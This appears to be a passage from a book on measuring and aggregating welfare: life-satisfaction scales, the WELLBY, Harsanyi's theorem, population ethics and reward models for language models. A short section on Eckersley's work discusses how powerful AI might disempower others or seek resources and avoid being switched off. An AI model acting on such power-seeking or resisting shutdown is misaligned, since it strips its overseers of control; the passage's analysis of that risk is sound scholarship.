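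Aston would rank higher even if the steps were much less uneven than this. Half of Barton's residents are four steps below Aston's, and the other half are five steps above. If each step between 1 and 5 were a quarter larger than each step between 5 and 10, the two towns would tie. If the difference were any greater, Aston would rank higher.

This can happen without anyone in either town changing an answer. The square root keeps the answers in the same order, and only the order has meaning on an ordinal scale. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that almost any finding based on such scales can be reversed in this way. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) summarises their argument as the claim that researchers cannot even say which of two groups is better off without strong assumptions about how people turn their feelings into answers.

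Some comparisons hold under any relabelling of the scale. If Aston had a smaller share of people than Barton at or below every point on the scale, no change in the size of the steps could put Barton ahead. The two towns don't meet this condition, because Aston has the smaller share at or below 4 (nobody, compared with half of Barton) but the larger share at or below 5 (everyone, compared with half of Barton).

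Bond and Lang's argument also applies to people who give the same answer. Two people who both answer 7 may not be equally satisfied, and if such differences were large and lopsided enough, they could reverse even a comparison that passed the test. Kaiser and Lepinteur found little sign of this in practice. They measured life satisfaction on both a stepped and a continuous scale and got nearly identical statistical results.

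### How uneven the steps are

Uneven use of the scale can in principle reverse a result, but this matters only if people use it unevenly enough. In April 2026 Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 549 people in Britain and 578 in the United States how satisfied they were with their lives, then showed them a line with a slider for each possible answer from 0 to 10. The sliders for 0 and 10 were fixed at the ends. The others started in random places, and people moved them until the gaps matched what they had meant by the numbers. They had to spend at least a minute on this and pass a comprehension test.

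The researchers scored each person's gaps from 0 (all the same size) to 1 (the whole scale is a single jump between two neighbouring answers). The score is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the largest it could be. If the ten gaps on a 0–10 scale add up to 10, the largest possible standard deviation is 3, so

unevenness = standard deviation of the gaps / 3.

The average score was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on how the researchers corrected for careless answers. About 36 per cent of people said they had meant the gaps to be equal, and very few scored above 0.5. Other methods mostly gave slightly lower figures. In one, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height, which showed how many centimetres each step covered.

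Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, but it allows large differences between steps. If each of the five lower steps is 1.5 and each of the five upper steps is 0.5, the lower steps are three times as large, yet the score is only 0.17. The square-root scale scores 0.25. The relabelling that makes Aston and Barton tie scores less than 0.04.

They then applied their measure to 73 papers on life satisfaction and happiness from leading economics journals, recalculating 28,522 estimates of how various factors relate to people's answers. For each estimate, they looked for the least uneven scale that would reverse its sign. They could reverse about 60 per cent of the estimates using any scale that kept the answers in order, but only about 25 per cent using scales with a plausible amount of unevenness.

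Even 25 per cent probably overstates the threat to economists' conclusions, because four fifths of the estimates are for background factors, such as age or religion, that the papers adjusted for but whose estimates they did not print. Among the findings that the papers discussed and reported as significant at the usual 5 per cent level, hardly any changed direction on a plausible scale. However, about 85 per cent of results with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 lost their significance. Bond and Lang are right about what the answers alone can prove, but evidence about how people use the scale rules out most of the reversals they warned about.

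### Why a price is more fragile than a direction

Uneven steps on the scale distort the relative sizes of effects more easily than their directions. Suppose losing a job lowers people's answers from 5 to 3 and a pay rise lifts them from 7 to 8. If all steps are equal, the job loss matters twice as much as the pay rise. If each lower step has a size of 1.5 and each upper step 0.5, it matters six times as much (3 against 0.5). If those sizes are swapped, it matters only two thirds as much (1 against 1.5). Losing a job is bad and a pay rise is good on all three scales. Unevenness has to cancel an effect completely to reverse the effect's direction, but it changes the ratio whenever the two effects fall on different parts of the scale.

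Nine of the papers estimated the effects of both unemployment and household income. Unemployment lowered life satisfaction and income raised it, on an even scale and on plausible uneven ones. But the average ratio of the effect of unemployment to the effect of log income ranged from −2 to −5 across plausible scales.

Kaiser and Lepinteur convert such a ratio into money using survey answers from 1.2 million Americans. With even steps the ratio is −1.647, so a person on the median income of $54,000 would need an extra

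$54,000 × (e^1.647 − 1) ≈ $226,000

a year to make up for being unemployed. With plausible unevenness the sum could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

The WELLBY's price depends on the same kind of comparison. On the income route, the price is income divided by β, and β changes with the size of the steps. The QALY route assumes that the seven steps from 1 to 8 are equal. A single price also hides differences between people at different points on the scale. If steps below 5 have a size of 1.5, steps above 5 have a size of 0.5, and an average step is priced at £16,500, a point is worth £24,750 to people below 5 and £8,250 to people above it. The council's befriending scheme would then have benefits of £2.9 million if all its clients started below 5, and less than £1 million if they all started above it.

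Officials can therefore be fairly confident that the scheme would make people more satisfied, but much less confident that its benefits exceed its cost by £250,000. They could recalculate the benefits with several plausible sets of steps, as Kaiser and Lepinteur recommend for ratios. The choice between β = 0.35 and β = 1.96 would still change the price more than any plausible unevenness in the steps.

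### When one person's 6 is another person's 7

People can also use evenly spaced scales differently. Suppose each person's answer is

answer = s + t × satisfaction,

where s shifts all of a person's answers up or down and t stretches or squeezes them. Ines and Tom both join the befriending scheme, and it does them equal good. If Tom is simply gloomier with numbers and always answers one point lower than Ines would (a lower s), his answer still rises as much as hers. In a trial that assigns people at random, such habits also balance out between the groups. But if Tom avoids extreme answers and his t is half hers, his answer rises half as much. The Treasury's method then values his gain at half of hers.

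Researchers can look for such differences by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary lives. In 2014 Viola Angelini and colleagues did this with people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. Differences in how people used the scale explained much of the gap between countries' scores, and correcting for them changed the countries' ranking. Comparisons within Britain may be safer, since people there share a language and many standards. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that age, sex and similar traits explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in how unevenly people spaced the steps of the scale, but this does not rule out that some people shift or squeeze the whole scale.

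Imaginary lives are an imperfect check, because people may disagree about how good a life is as well as which number to give it. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked a British sample to rate five lives, from a person with a job she loves and plenty of friends to one who is lonely and too ill to work. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. But in an early test, some people rated a better life below a worse one and explained that they needed challenge rather than a "perfect life". The researchers treated such answers as misunderstandings, though those answers could also reflect a considered view of what makes a life go well.

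Even if Tom and Ines agreed perfectly about the scale, a one-point rise might not be an equally large gain in welfare for each of them. Showing that the gains are equal requires an interpersonal comparison, which social choice theorists have tried to justify on other grounds.

### Who gets the points

MacLennan and Stead note that under a linear price, a gain counts the same whether the recipient starts at 2 or at 8. A loss of 0.7 for one person also counts the same as a loss of 0.1 for each of seven people. Officials chose a linear price partly because it is simple and partly to treat people alike, which is also why a WELLBY has the same price whatever the person's income.

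Most people in Cooper and colleagues' study wanted something else. In April 2025 the researchers asked 300 people to imagine being a policymaker choosing between two policies. One would give everybody the same life satisfaction, while the other would leave some people better off and some worse off. The choice would also affect the participants, who would not know in advance whether they would gain or lose. The researchers kept reducing the share of people who would lose under the unequal policy until the participant accepted it.

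In choices that didn't involve deaths, 87 per cent of participants were averse to inequality. The median participant's answers implied that about four people had to move up a level to make up for each one who moved down. Most people were also more cautious when choosing for society than in similar choices about their own lives. Participants' politics made no detectable difference.

The researchers used these answers to work out what level of life satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual spread in Britain, where the average was 7.45. The average participant's valuation put this level at 6.53, and the median participant's put it at 5.69. These large sacrifices for equality, of 0.9 and 1.8 points, are probably overestimates, because people tend to give small probabilities too much weight and some of the choices involved very small ones. A typical correction for this reduced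 both sacrifices to about 0.7 points at most but did not eliminate the preference for equality. The sample was also small and the choices were imaginary.

Aversion to inequality is a second reason to prefer Aston. Even if every step on the scale is the same size, someone might prefer a town where everybody is at 5 to one where half the people are at 1. Taking square roots can therefore either correct the measurement or express a judgement that the worst-off should come first. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, just as Nadia's utilities could reflect either how good her pain-free days were or how she felt about risk. Some defend averages by saying that people see the steps as equal, and Cooper and colleagues make the related point that equal steps in satisfaction need not be equally important.

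### Getting used to hardship

Margaret has lived in a damp flat for ten years and rates her life satisfaction at 7. Her neighbour, who moved into an equally damp flat last month, rates hers at 5. If repairs would bring both of them to 8, the landlord would produce one WELLBY a year by repairing Margaret's flat and three by repairing her neighbour's. The damp in Margaret's flat counts for less because she has got used to it. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1980s that such adaptation makes people's own reports a poor guide to how badly off they are. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to be content with little, so a government that relied on their answers would give the lowest priority to those who had endured the most hardship.

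Margaret may have answered 7 because she really has become happier, perhaps by spending more time with friends elsewhere. Or she may feel no better than her neighbour but have lowered her idea of what a 10 would be, which the researcher Mark Fabian calls scale norming. In that case her answer is wrong even as a report of her satisfaction, and better survey questions might correct it. If she is happier, a hedonist should accept the 7, but an objective list theorist can reply that a damp home is bad for her whether or not she minds it.

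Defenders of the method reply, with good evidence, that people do not get used to everything. Andrew Clark and colleagues followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012 and found that life satisfaction fell when people became poor and showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor. HM Treasury reports the same pattern for unemployment. British people who lose their jobs rate their life satisfaction about 0.46 points lower for as long as they are out of work, on top of any effect of the lost income. Over five years, that is a loss of 2.3 WELLBYs, or about £38,000 before discounting. If the effect halved every year, the loss would be only 0.9 WELLBYs, or less than £15,000. By measuring life satisfaction over time, researchers can find out which hardships people get used to, instead of assuming that they get used to all of them or none.

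This reply works less well for people who have never known anything better. A study that follows people into poverty can compare their answers before and after, but someone born into poverty has no earlier answer. For such people, officials need other evidence alongside the WELLBY. The Office for National Statistics already tracks health, crime, housing and access to nature, and a survey of damp flats would list both Margaret's and her neighbour's for repair. Using that evidence doesn't dismiss Margaret's judgement of her own life, since she can be content with a 7 and still want the damp fixed.

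## Harsanyi's theorem and adding up different people's utilities

When the Treasury adds up changes in life satisfaction, it assumes that a point is worth the same whoever gains it. In 1955 John Harsanyi published a theorem that seems to justify adding without that assumption. Suppose that people's preferences and society's ranking are all consistent, and that society ranks two outcomes equally whenever everyone is indifferent between them. Then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Earlier utilitarians already held that the goodness of an outcome is the sum of how good it is for each person, but *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) says they took the adding for granted and credits Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it.

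### What the theorem states

"Society's ranking" means somebody's judgement of what would be best for the group as a whole, so it could belong to a planner, a minister or a voter. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the expected-utility conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence).
2. Society's ranking satisfies them too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

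Let u₁, …, uₙ be utility functions for the n people and W one for society. Then there are weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that, for every outcome x,

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c.

These assumptions allow a weight to be zero or negative. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies the theorem to combining objectives for AI systems, keeps this version so that a sociopath's pleasure in harm can count against an outcome. Making all the weights positive requires a stronger condition called strong Pareto. If everyone ranks p at least as high as q, society must too, and if someone also strictly prefers p, society must strictly prefer p.

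### A proof for two people

*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) gives the example of someone who can't use his ticket to a Mozart concert and has to decide which friend should have it. Call the friends Ann and Bo. In outcome X Ann gets the ticket, in Y Bo gets it, and in O nobody does. Set each friend's scale so that going to the concert has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of 0, and let W(O) be 0.

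The owner could also sell the ticket and buy his friends two cheap seats at another concert. Call this outcome Z, and suppose that Ann gives it a utility of 0.5 and Bo 0.4. Now compare two lotteries:

- L gives Z with a probability of 50 per cent, and O otherwise.
- M gives X with a probability of 25 per cent, Y with 20 per cent, and O otherwise.

Ann's expected utility is 0.25 in both lotteries, and Bo's is 0.2 in both. Since both friends are indifferent, society must be indifferent as well. Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility, so

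0.5 × W(Z) = 0.25 × W(X) + 0.2 × W(Y),

and therefore W(Z) = 0.5 × W(X) + 0.4 × W(Y). This is a weighted sum of the friends' utilities, and the weights are W(X) and W(Y). If Ann's utility for Z were a and Bo's b, M would give X with probability a/2 and Y with probability b/2, and the same steps would lead to

W(Z) = W(X) × a + W(Y) × b.

A similar comparison works for outcomes better than the concert or worse than missing it. Strong Pareto makes both weights positive. Because Ann prefers X to O and Bo is indifferent between them, society must prefer X to O, so W(X) is greater than 0. By the same reasoning, W(Y) is greater than 0.

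The utilities add up because the comparison replaces an outcome in which both friends gain something with chances of outcomes in which only one gains, and expected utility is a sum of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their chances. The full theorem covers any number of people and doesn't need outcomes like X and Y that benefit only one of them. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) notes that Harsanyi's own proof was incomplete, but others have since proved the theorem rigorously. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that even if society's ranking slightly violates a Pareto condition, which the theorem assumes, it is still close to a weighted sum.

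Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bo support opposing teams, and each is 80 per cent sure that their own team will win tomorrow's match. Both would rather give the ticket to whoever's team wins than toss a coin for it. But one of them will get the ticket either way, so a society that counts them equally has no reason to prefer the match to the coin. It would have to overrule their unanimous preference, which seems reasonable, since they share that preference only because they disagree about who will win.

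### The missing weights

In the proof, both friends get a 1 for going to the concert, but their preferences don't require this. Suppose Bo would like a trip to Salzburg even more, and assigns 1 to Salzburg and 0.6 to the concert.

| Outcome | Ann | Bo | Sum | Bo, doubled | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: Ann gets the ticket | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y: Bo gets the ticket | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

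With the original numbers, the outcome Ann prefers has the higher sum. The unit of Bo's scale is arbitrary, so doubling his numbers changes none of his preferences, but it gives the outcome he prefers the higher sum.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. A society that prefers X could give both friends a weight of 1 on the original numbers, and lower Bo's weight to 0.5 when Bo's numbers are doubled. But the theorem also allows a society that prefers Y, or one that gives Ann's preferances a million times the weight of Bo's. It proves that suitable weights exist, but gives no way to find them. Harsanyi wanted a theory that treats people equally, so he needed a further argument for how to set the weights, and others have proposed different ones.

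### Giving everyone the same range

One proposal is to give each person's worst outcome 0 and their best 1, then add the numbers across people. This is appealing because, as in a vote, nobody can gain influence by using bigger numbers. But the answer depends on which outcomes set the range, as it did with Marta's assistant and the €150 voucher. If only X and Y count, each friend gives the ticket a 1, and they tie. If a trip to Salzburg counts too, Bo's number for the concert falls to 0.6 and Ann gets the ticket, although nobody is offering Bo the trip.

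*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives both versions from axioms. One uses only the options available now, and the other uses every outcome that could arise in that kind of situation. The paper borrows an example that shows how much the difference can matter. Four children would each get 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under option y. A fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If these two options set the range, each of the first four children scores x as 1 and y as 0, and the fifth does the opposite, so x wins by 4 to 1.

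If we also include outcomes in which each of the other children dies instead, an extra toy takes up perhaps a thousandth of a child's range, so x scores 4 and y almost 5. The wider range gives the right answer here, but somebody has to decide how wide to make it, and if it includes centuries of torture, even a broken leg will count for almost nothing.

Giving everyone's utilities the same range also makes an assumption about people. Peitler and Schlag require society's ranking to stay the same if two people swap preferences. If Ann feels everything intensely and Bo is placid, but their choices between gambles follow the same pattern, this method treats their gains as equal. This rule is defensible for officials who want to avoid favouritism, but it doesn't measure who gains more.

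### Imagining oneself as either friend

Harsanyi's own proposal, from 1953, was to imagine an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society. She would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If V is the observer's utility for being a particular person in a particular situation, she prefers to give Ann the ticket when

½V(Ann goes) + ½V(Bo misses it) > ½V(Ann misses it) + ½V(Bo goes).

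Rearranging this gives

V(Ann goes) − V(Ann misses it) > V(Bo goes) − V(Bo misses it).

The equal chances stop the observer from favouring either friend, but she still has to put all four situations on one scale. Before she can use the method, she must be able to judge whether the inequality holds, that is, whether Ann would gain more than Bo. Hammond obtains a common scale by letting the observer choose the probability of becoming each person, but this also requires a preference about whom to be, which two observers might not share.

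Some philosophers reject the assumption of equal chances. John Rawls argued that people who didn't know their place in society would choose principles that make the worst-off as well off as possible. His approach also requires comparisons between people, but of their levels of welfare rather than the sizes of their gains. More recently, Weithman argues in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that the equal-chance assumption is untenable in the form Lara Buchak uses.

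### Judging directly who gains more

The owner of the ticket would probably ask himself which friend would enjoy the concert more. In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that such judgements have no place in science. Ann can look into her own mind but not Bo's, so no observation could settle which of them gets more from Mozart. Robbins later retold a story about a Brahmin who heard an explanation of Bentham's doctrine and replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this, but he didn't think he could refute it scientifically. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, as long as economists admitted that this was an ethical assumption.

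Harsanyi answered that a person's utility depends on his situation and on facts about him, such as his genes, education and experience, through psychological laws that are the same for everyone. We know little about these laws, so we will make mistakes when we judge other people's utility, especially if they come from very different cultures, but that doesn't make our judgements meaningless. He had also argued in 1955 that if two people are alike in every respect we can observe, ordinary inductive reasoning counts against supposing that one of them secretly feels much more. But he accepted that if people claim to love a kind of abstract art he doesn't enjoy, he may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

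This is a good answer to the Brahmin, who has offered no evidence of any difference, but it works less well for finding exact weights. Laws that predicted only Ann's and Bo's preferences would not fix the unit of each scale, so Harsanyi's laws must also predict something else, such as how much satisfaction each of them feels. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng proposes a unit from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth: the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive. If the concert would raise Ann's happiness by eight such steps and Bo's by five, Ann gains more. But this method works only if welfare consists of happiness and every perceptible step matters equally, whoever feels it.

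John Broome suggests that when we judge that Bo's benefit should count for more than Ann's, we are also deciding that it is the larger benefit, so we don't need to measure the benefits first. The weights are then equal by definition, but somebody still has to make that judgement, because it doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Utilities from gambles and amounts of welfare

Amartya Sen and, later, the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's sum need not be a sum of welfare, even if people like Ann and Bo settle on a common unit. The theorem adds up numbers that represent preferences between gambles, and if people are cautious, these numbers may rise more slowly than their welfare.

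Suppose welfare has its own scale, and each friend's utility is the square root of that friend's welfare. Society has to choose between two policies.

| Policy | Ann's welfare | Bo's welfare | Total welfare | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 36 | 0 | 36 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| Equal | 16 | 16 | 32 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula ranks the equal policy higher, although a utilitarian who adds up welfare would choose the unequal one. So even if all the theorem's assumptions are true, its conclusion may be closer to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

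Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, calls this objection a "semantic storm in a teacup". She compares it to asking whether one cubic package is twice as big as another. Everyone agrees which package is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, face area or volume. In her view, people who talked about welfare before the 1940s likewise agreed, more or less, about which lives were better, but they had no exact meaning for how much better. Harsanyi could therefore give "welfare" an exact meaning by tying it to choices between gambles, much as physicists chose between two exact meanings of "mass" after Einstein. With that meaning, the theorem supports a weighted form of utilitarianism, though Greaves accepts that it doesn't make the weights equal. Ng (1999) goes further in defending Harsanyi, arguing that the two kinds of utility are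 the same quantity apart from the zero.

Greaves is right that the critics need to explain what their other scale, such as the square of utility in the table, measures. She considers several candidates, including counting perceptible steps of happiness or measuring whatever in the brain underlies it, such as a hormone. But she sees no reason why equal numbers of steps, or equal amounts of a hormone, should matter equally to a person's life. Choices between gambles at least reflect how much the outcomes matter to people.

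Her defence limits what the theorem supports, though. If "welfare" means utility derived from preferences between gambles, the theorem supports adding up only that utility. It doesn't support adding up QALYs or points of life satisfaction, because neither is measured with gambles. NICE's interviewers ask about lengths of life, and the Treasury relies on survey answers. Someone who dislikes inequality in life satisfaction can therefore accept every premise of the theorem and still reject the Treasury's sum.

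### Tossing a coin for the ticket

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that society's ranking should satisfy independence. Suppose Ann and Bo have equal claims to a ticket, so society is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Bo. Independence implies that tossing a coin for the ticket is exactly as good as giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bo a fair chance.

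A judge took the same view in a case where lives were at stake. In 1841, after a shipwreck, a seaman named Holmes helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said that those on board should have drawn lots, partly because lots would guard against partiality and oppression. A follower of Harsanyi can accept that reason, because favouritism makes outcomes worse. But Diamond claims that the coin is fairer even if nobody would have cheated.

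Epstein and Segal replace independence with conditions that make a fair coin better than either of two tied outcomes whenever people disagree about which they prefer. Society's ranking then follows a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple example is to multiply them. If going to the concert has a utility of 2 and missing it 1, then

- giving Ann the ticket scores 2 × 1 = 2
- tossing a coin scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

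Harsanyi answered in 1975 that chance already largely decides people's genes and circumstances, and he asked why an official's lottery should be any fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Few people would want the state to reshuffle everyone's genes at random, even if it could. Another worry is that a society that prefers a coin toss to choosing a winner outright would never stop tossing. Once Ann has won, giving her the ticket scores 2 and another toss scores 2.25, so society would toss again each time.

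Epstein and Segal reply that Ann and Bo no longer have equal claims after a fair toss. If society judges the whole plan from the start, tossing again whenever Ann wins would leave her only a 25 per cent chance of the ticket. The expected utilities would be 1.25 and 1.75, and their product, about 2.19, is lower than with one toss, so the plan with one toss is better. The same reply applies to the genes, since nature's lottery may already have given everyone an equal chance. This answers the objection that Diamond's view leads to absurd results, but society must then consider chances that people had and lost, as Buchak's cautious chooser does when she sticks to her plan.

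Harsanyi's defenders can instead describe the outcomes more fully. Missing the concert after losing a fair toss is different from missing it without having had a chance. If Bo minds the difference, his utilities will reflect it, and society can prefer the coin without violating independence. But if neither friend minds the difference, Pareto indifference requires society to be indifferent to it too. Anyone who still prefers the coin must say that fairness matters even when it benefits nobody.

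### When the number of people varies

The theorem assumes a fixed group of people. Adding their utilities therefore always produces the same ranking as averaging them, because the average is the total divided by the same number. If a policy affects how many people will exist, the two rankings can differ, and both methods have results that most people find hard to accept.

Suppose 1,000 people have a welfare of 80 each, for a total of 80,000. A million people with lives barely worth living, at a welfare of 0.1 each, have a total of 100,000. Ranking by the total makes the second population better, a result that Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ranking by the average avoids this. But it makes adding one person with a terrible life at −100 to the original 1,000, which lowers the average to about 79.8, better than adding 1,000 people with good lives at 70, which lowers it to 75.

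The choice of zero also matters when the number of people varies. Adding 5 to everyone's utility raises every total by the same amount if the population is fixed, but it raises the total of a larger population more. Zero therefore has to mark a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Choices between gambles don't identify that point, because they are consistent with any choice of zero.

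Philosophers have looked for a better formula, and several have proved that none can satisfy every condition that seems obvious. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It states that no transitive ranking of populations satisfies all four of these conditions, other things being equal:

- **Quality.** There is at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
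- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any three welfare levels, high, middle and low, and any population at the high level. There is a larger population at the low level such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both populations to be at the middle level.
- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, the first is perfectly equal, and everyone in it has higher welfare than everyone in the second, then the first is better.
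- **Dominance Addition.** Raising the welfare of everyone in a population and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make it worse.

We need four populations to prove the theorem. For illustration, 100 and 101 represent very high welfare, and 1 to 3 represent very low positive welfare.

| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| A | n people at 100 |
| B | The same n people at 101, and m more at 1 |
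| C | n + m people at 2 |
| D | n + m people at 3 |

1. Let A be a population of the kind that Quality guarantees. It is at least as good as D, however large m is.
2. By Egalitarian Dominance, D is better than C.
3. By Inequality Aversion, we can choose m so that C is at least as good as B.
4. By transitivity, A is therefore better than B. But B is A with everyone better off and some worthwhile lives added, so Dominance Addition rules this out.

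The proof doesn't assume that the ranking is complete, so calling some populations incomparable isn't enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. We have to weaken or give up transitivity or one of the conditions. Many utilitarians give up Quality and accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Should a powerful machine be unsure of its objective?

Eckersley, who worked at the Partnership on AI, concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective that completely ranks every outcome. He means weapons and medical decision software, as well as more general future systems. Any such ranking must violate one of the conditions, and people disagree about which one. Learning the objective from human choices doesn't help if the result is a complete ranking, because the theorem still applies. He considers two kinds of uncertain objective.

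In one, the machine treats some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. Eckersley proves that at least two of the comparisons in such a cycle must be left unranked, because if only one were, transitivity would settle it from the others. A machine could, for example, rank A above D and D above C but treat B as incomparable with both A and C. If it accepts any option that isn't worse than its present one, it could go from A to B, from B to C and from C to D, replacing a small, flourishing population with a vast one that it ranks lower. Like Amara with her £500, it can avoid this by remembering what it has given up.

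In the other, the machine gives each possible complete ranking a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 25 per cent or more. For a cycle of n + 1 comparisons, the lower bound on the largest probability is 1/(n + 1). If the machine is certain of Egalitarian Dominance, the bound for the other three conditions rises to a third. But a machine that averages utilities over these possibilities, as Marta's assistant did, ends up with one complete ranking again. Eckersley suggests other rules, such as choosing at random among the actions that are likely enough to be best, or asking a human when the leading option is only slightly ahead. He admits that no way of acting on an incomplete ranking is ideal.

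He also thinks machines would be safer if they were uncertain about their objectives. He conjectures that a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, because they might get in its way. He suggests that an uncertain agent will do this only to those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He compares machines that are certain of their objectives to totalitarian movements that were sure they knew what was best.

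These conjectures are much less secure than the theorems. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any objective, so a machine that is uncertain about what is good still has reasons to seek them. People who can switch it off threaten nearly every objective it might turn out to have, so they could fall under Eckersley's exception. In the assistance games, uncertainty made the machine defer because it believed Marta knew something it didn't, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about how to rank populations A to D.

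His practical advice is still sound where people have time to decide. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, also recommend giving AI systems only a partial ranking of what society prefers, because a complete one is unattainable in practice. Researchers are working out how to combine the preferences of people who, like Amara, each have several utility functions. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) gives conditions under which, if everyone in a society has the same set of utility functions, society must have that set too. Software that uses such a set could narrow the options and let people choose among them, as with the rules for donated livers. Leaving the choice to people is much harder when a system has to act thousands of times a day with nobody watching.

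## Estimating values from the choices of people and language models

A system that acts thousands of times a day can't ask people what they want each time, so developers collect people's choices in advance and fit numbers to them. Economists and psychologists have long done the same to learn what people value. Representation theorems assume that a person's answers never vary, but people disagree with each other and sometimes answer the same question differently. Researchers therefore use models in which people are more likely, but not certain, to choose the option with the higher number.

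### From noisy choices to scores

Suppose a travel company shows its customers two holiday cottages at a time and asks which they would rather stay in. They choose the Harbour over the Mill 75 times in 100, and the Mill over the Barn 75 times in 100. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score s and assumes that

P(A chosen over B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

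The chance that an option is chosen depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each option a 50 per cent chance, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73 per cent chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95 per cent.

The odds of choosing A over B are e^(s_A − s_B) to 1, so odds of 3 to 1 mean a difference in scores of ln 3, or about 1.1. If the Barn scores 0, the Mill scores 1.1 and the Harbour 2.2. The model predicts that customers will choose the Harbour over the Barn at odds of 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, no three scores fit all the choices exactly. A computer can still find the scores that make the observed choices most probable, but the poor fit suggests that one score per cottage doesn't explain the choices.

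The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, treats each option's utility as varying from one occasion to the next. It follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the person picks whichever option is higher at that moment. This gives

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If every cottage has the same σ, the prediction for the Harbour against the Barn is 91 per cent, almost the same as before. But the Thurstonian model can also give each option its own spread. If two means differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, people choose the better option 92 per cent of the time. If one of the spreads is 2, they choose it only 69 per cent of the time.

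In both models, the unit of the scores is set by the noise in people's choices, so a difference in scores measures how reliably people choose one option over another, which is not always how much they care. Almost everyone offered £10 or £11 takes the £11, so it scores far higher, even though the extra pound hardly matters to them. People choosing between two careers may split almost evenly, which gives the careers similar scores even when a great deal is at stake.

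Developers use the Bradley–Terry formula to train language models, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the field's usual methods. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers then train a second network, called a reward model, to score any answer to a request. If it scores the chosen answer at 2 and the other at 1, the formula gives the rater's choice a probability of 73 per cent, and training widens the gap between the scores. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers, including ones no rater has seen, earn higher scores.

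Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write the same assumption in a more general form. The probability of a choice c is proportional to e^(β × U(c)), where U(c) is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. Since only the product of β and U affects the probabilities, choices alone cannot separate them. Customers who pick the Harbour three times in four may like it better and usually choose well, or they may like the Mill better and usually choose badly, which would make β negative. We reject the second explanation because of what we already assume about people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that preferring simpler explanations isn't enough to rule it out.

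### Choosing between two lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to whole lives. They started from 28 short life stories that a research assistant had written by early November 2022, before language models were in wide use. Each story covers a person's work, family, friendships, hobbies and death. They then varied the details at random. Age at death ranged from 60 to 90, and household income ranged from a third below to a third above what was normal for the job. Some stories gained a sentence about hardship at work, such as stress or irregular hours, and others a sentence about good health.

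This produced 21,270 different pairs of lives. In March and April 2025, Americans read pairs and answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?", making 31,272 choices in all. The researchers later gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, and told it to answer as an American adult would. The human results were still unpublished, so the model could not have learned them from its training data.

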